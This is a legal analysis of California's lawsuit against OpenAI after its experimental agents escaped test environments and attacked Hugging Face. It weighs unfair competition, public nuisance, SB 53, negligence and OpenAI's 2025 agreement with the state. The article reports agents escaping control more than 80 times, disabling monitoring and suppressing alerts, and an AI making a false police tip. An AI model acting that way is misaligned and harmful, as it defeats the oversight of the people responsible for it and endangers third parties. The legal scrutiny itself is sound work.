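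Bonta's more contentious allegations concern what OpenAI had told the public beforehand. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI misleadingly claimed to monitor its models robustly, test them in secure environments, and run its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

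Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, Xinhua reports, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI may have a harmless explanation, such as having included minor events in its count for the state that it had not thought worth publishing. Even so, people who relied on its public reports would have thought the problem was about a third as common as it was.

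Bonta had opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. He alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives the obstruction charge as much prominence as the hacking.

No court has tested these allegations. Bonta makes them on "information and belief", a standard phrase for claims a party believes but has not yet proved.

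### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) also quotes him describing "an extensive and transparent effort" since July. That effort included technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions.

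The first point has some merit. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, the nonprofit groups suing five AI companies had four days earlier cited incidents involving Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Johnson notes that METR has told Congress many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing.

Pointing to an industry-wide problem is a poor defence to a claim of deception. If OpenAI told people that it constantly supervised its tests and it did not, its rivals' failures do not make the statement true. Those failures would help OpenAI more in a negligence case, where a court compares a company's precautions with those of similar companies.

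Bonta repeated in his November 22 newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have filed a formal answer yet. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

### Why SB 53 is missing from the caption

On the complaint's first page, Bonta cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance. He does not mention SB 53 there or in his opening paragraphs, and neither Xinhua nor Boone describes a claim under it.

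California had already said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under that law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and copying datasets causes neither. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July incident came closer to that definition, and a regulator could plausibly have decided the other way. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom had been wrong to veto his broader first bill.

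OpenAI's duty to follow its statutory framework is separate from its reporting duty, so the reporting threshold doesn't settle whether it broke that framework. But the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the statutory framework mostly covers models OpenAI has released, while the Preparedness Framework also covers internal ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models inside the company, so the legally binding framework covered them less fully than the voluntary Preparedness Framework did.

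Bonta could also have sued under SB 53's ban on false statements, but he would have had to show that OpenAI's assurances concerned "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines narrowly. The Unfair Competition Law has no such limit.

SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, and courts let a plaintiff prove one by "borrowing" a violation of almost any other law. Bonta could argue that OpenAI violated the framework SB 53 requires and that this was also unfair competition. He does not need that argument, because the Unfair Competition Law separately bans "unfair" and "fraudulent" practices.

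### A false description and a vague promise

"Fraudulent" has a broader meaning here than in an ordinary fraud case. Bonta has to show that a practice was likely to mislead members of the public. He does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to mislead them, that anyone relied on its statements, or that anyone lost money. This is why a descriptive disclosure can create more legal risk for a company than a statement that sounds like a promise.

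Suppose OpenAI had published the sentence "We monitor our cybersecurity tests." It contains no promise, so nobody could sue to make OpenAI monitor future tests, but investigators could check it against the company's logs. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that the monitors it uses to read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". On that evidence, the sentence would have been false about these tests unless OpenAI was monitoring them in some other way.

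OpenAI might say that the test was under "strict control". On June 27 its staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI could offer this as proof that somebody was supervising. Bonta could use the same record to show that the company had a warning and carried on, which would make that claim harder to defend.

If OpenAI had instead written "We will keep strengthening our oversight as our models improve," Bonta would have a much weaker case. The sentence sets no date or standard, and almost any new safeguard would satisfy it. He would probably need internal messages showing that nobody at OpenAI intended to strengthen oversight. Without them, a court might treat the sentence as puffery.

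The assurances that Bonta describes also differ in how easily they can be disproved. "Constant" oversight is fairly easy to disprove, because a single unsupervised weekend would be enough. "Robust" monitoring is closer to an opinion. A claim that a test environment is secure falls in between, since agents escaped from this one, but people call a building secure without meaning that nobody could ever break in. Much of this part of the case could therefore depend on the exact words OpenAI used and where it used them.

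A safety statement that was accurate when published can also become misleading later. For example, a company might write that it monitors every test, then start a new kind of test without monitors and leave the old sentence on its website.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public. OpenAI's best defense is probably that ordinary ChatGPT users did not care how it isolated experimental models. Bonta's claim looks strongest as it applies to businesses that give OpenAI's agents access to their systems.

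Bonta also charges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, but a company does not break the law just by ignoring its own rules, and his opening paragraphs do not identify the rules. A breach could still be useful evidence. If engineers were instructed in writing to run a monitor and did not, OpenAI would struggle to describe a public statement about constant monitoring as an honest mistake.

### Public nuisance

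Bonta's second claim, public nuisance, does not depend on anything OpenAI wrote. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road or river. He argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against it.

California judges have accepted broad public nuisance claims of this kind. In 2017 a state appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers because it thought nuisance law was a bad way to regulate products.

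OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed a few identifiable organisations, not a right shared by the public, and that it has since fixed the problem. Bonta's allegation of more than 80 incidents is partly an answer to that argument. He also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone. Bonta is using this candid disclosure as evidence that the danger continues.

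### Florida and other states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The suit is about ChatGPT's effect on its users. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists four claims of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two under product liability law, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance.

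University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) notes that the Florida Attorney General's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental-control page. The Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe while ignoring warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Parents might well read a page about parental controls before letting a child use ChatGPT, so Florida should find it easier than California to show that the statements mattered to customers. Florida may have more trouble proving the statements false, because "safe" is vague and children can come to harm for many reasons.

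At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT when Bonta filed his complaint, according to Boone. The states say the chatbot harms children and deceives adults, for example by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia. OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

More cases about the hacking could follow. In August, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws in connection with the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

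### A published policy as evidence of negligence

Negligence claims are more useful to injured people than to regulators. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, breached that duty, and caused their injury. A safety document can help show the breach, even if the plaintiff had never heard of it.

Suppose a developer states in its safety framework that a person reviews every alert from its test environment within an hour. Nobody reviews an alert over a weekend, and agents that escaped the test environment shut down a hospital's computers. A patient harmed because of the delayed review could show the jury the framework as evidence that the developer had foreseen the danger and considered the precaution practical.

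California has long allowed this kind of argument. In Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, the state's Supreme Court held that an employer's safety rules could be evidence of what due care required. Such rules are not conclusive, so the developer could argue to the jury that a one-hour review was stricter than reasonable care required. The patient would also still have to prove that a prompt review would have prevented the shutdown.

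Warnings can serve a similar purpose. The nonprofits suing five AI companies quote Anthropic's chief executive putting the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund. An injured person could use the same statements in a negligence suit to show that a company had foreseen the danger, though the nonprofits' own case is not about negligence.

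### Taking on a safety task and doing it badly

The law does not usually require people to protect strangers from dangers they did not create, but someone who starts to provide protection can become liable for doing it carelessly. American courts generally ask whether the defendant undertook a service that it should have recognised as necessary for someone's safety. They then ask whether its carelessness increased the danger, whether it had taken over someone else's duty, or whether someone was harmed by relying on it.

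The doctrine of negligent undertaking, which covers those who take on a safety task for someone else, fits outside testers better than OpenAI. An evaluator takes on such a task when it agrees to check a developer's test environment, and it could be negligent if it approves the environment without looking at half the controls. A developer that monitors its own agents is managing a danger it created, so the ordinary rules of negligence already apply. The doctrine could still matter if the developer had agreed to monitor a hospital's agents.

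The scope of the task is often decisive. Dow Chemical had researched silicone for Dow Corning, a related company that made breast implants. Women who said the implants had injured them argued that Dow Chemical had taken on a duty to protect them. California's Supreme Court disagreed in Artiglio v. Corning (1998), largely because the research was too limited and too remote from the implants. A developer that publishes general safety research could make the same defense.

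A promise to monitor is also usually a weaker basis for a claim than starting to monitor. Because the doctrine covers physical harm, Hugging Face could not easily use it to recover the cost of investigating an intrusion.

### Does this punish high standards?

One developer might promise to review alerts within an hour but take three hours, while another promises nothing and takes a day. If agents escape from both, the first developer's opponents can use its written promise against it, even though it was more careful than the second.

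In New York, breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. The state's highest court held this in 2005, when it ruled against an opera-goer who had sued the Metropolitan Opera after another member of the audience fell on her. She had argued that staff broke the opera house's own rules about escorting people to their seats. A developer in New York could therefore set itself an unusually strict standard with less fear that breaking it would be used as evidence of negligence.

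California leaves more of this to the jury. It does bar using safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that defendants will not hesitate to make them. In a negligence case, that rule should protect the stronger safeguards OpenAI has adopted since July, but it would not protect a policy OpenAI published before the attack.

The objection is fairly persuasive for internal targets that go well beyond what other companies do, but less so for a standard that a company advertises to win customers or discourage regulation, since the company has already benefited from people believing it. Staying silent also carries some risk, because the second developer in the example could still lose if most of its competitors review alerts within a few hours.

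### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

OpenAI had made a different kind of safety commitment to Bonta a year before he sued. In 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, while keeping it under the original nonprofit's control. Bonta supervises charitable assets in California and could have objected. He agreed not to, relying on the commitments in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that both sides signed on October 27.

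Unlike the White House pledges, this agreement was a clear exchange, and it sends disputes to San Francisco Superior Court. It has no end date and ends only if both Bonta's office and OpenAI consent in writing. Anthropic, by contrast, can replace its RSP on its own in a day.

Some terms are precise. OpenAI has to give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, certain reductions in the nonprofit's rights, or a move out of California. The nonprofit also has to pay for the experts he hires to review such a change. Within a year, it had to have at least one director, besides the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, who served only on the nonprofit's board. But the promise to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens" would be almost as hard to enforce as anything in a voluntary framework.

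The committee can require safeguards and stop a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for delays twice. But OpenAI agreed only that the committee would have this power and did not specify when the committee must use it, so approving a dangerous model would not breach the agreement. OpenAI must notify Bonta before making material changes to the committee's authority, which suggests it can make some changes without his consent.

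Another term says that the company's charter requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security issues. Read literally, the term commits OpenAI only to having this rule in its charter, so a director who ignored the rule might break Delaware company law without breaching the agreement with California. Bonta would also need evidence of what the directors had considered, and staff may have made the decisions that led to the July attack without consulting the directors. These difficulties may be why he did not base his suit on the agreement, although he has not said so.

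Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, recorded its terms in a Statement of No Objection from Attorney General Kathy Jennings, and they overlap heavily with California's. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists advance notice of significant governance changes and two directors, including the committee's chair, who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Jennings would be the obvious official to enforce Delaware's terms.

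Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against that. But Not For Private Gain found no sign in September 2026 that the committee had dedicated staff, and OpenAI had not yet named the second director, who was due by late October.

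### What a court could award

The routes differ as much in what they can achieve as in what a claimant has to prove.

| Route | Who can bring a claim | Money | Court orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | Up to $2,500 per violation in prosecutors' cases, plus restitution | Yes |
| Public nuisance | Public officials, and people with a special injury | Mainly the cost of removing the danger | Yes |
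| SB 53 | Attorney General only | Up to $1 million per violation | None in the penalty clause |
| Negligence | Usually the injured person | Compensation | Rarely |
| California's 2025 agreement | Bonta's office, as a party | No set penalty | For the court to decide |

Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), and wants Altman to be personally liable. Bonta has named only the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, though his suit also covers 100 unnamed defendants whom he may identify later. He is also asking OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

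The Unfair Competition Law's $2,500 penalty is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but it applies to each violation. The law does not define a violation, so the total depends on how courts count them. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted the people who had heard the false statements, not the statements themselves. Judges have since used other methods where those fitted the facts better.

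If a judge treated each of 80 losses of control as a violation by both defendants, the maximum penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If the judge instead counted a violation for each of 100,000 customers who had read a misleading statement, the maximum would be $250 million for each defendant.

Courts have imposed penalties on that scale. A California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. An appeals court cut this to about $302 million in 2022 because the state had not proved what the company's sales staff said in many of their conversations. Bonta might similarly struggle to prove how many people read a system card or a blog post about testing. When setting penalties, judges must also consider how serious and deliberate the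 violations were, how long they lasted and how much the defendant can afford.

The orders Bonta wants could matter more to OpenAI than the money. A judge could require it to monitor every cybersecurity test, even if it had never promised to. If OpenAI then intentionally disobeyed, the judge could hold it in contempt, and the state could seek up to $6,000 for each violation, with each day of a continuing breach counted separately.
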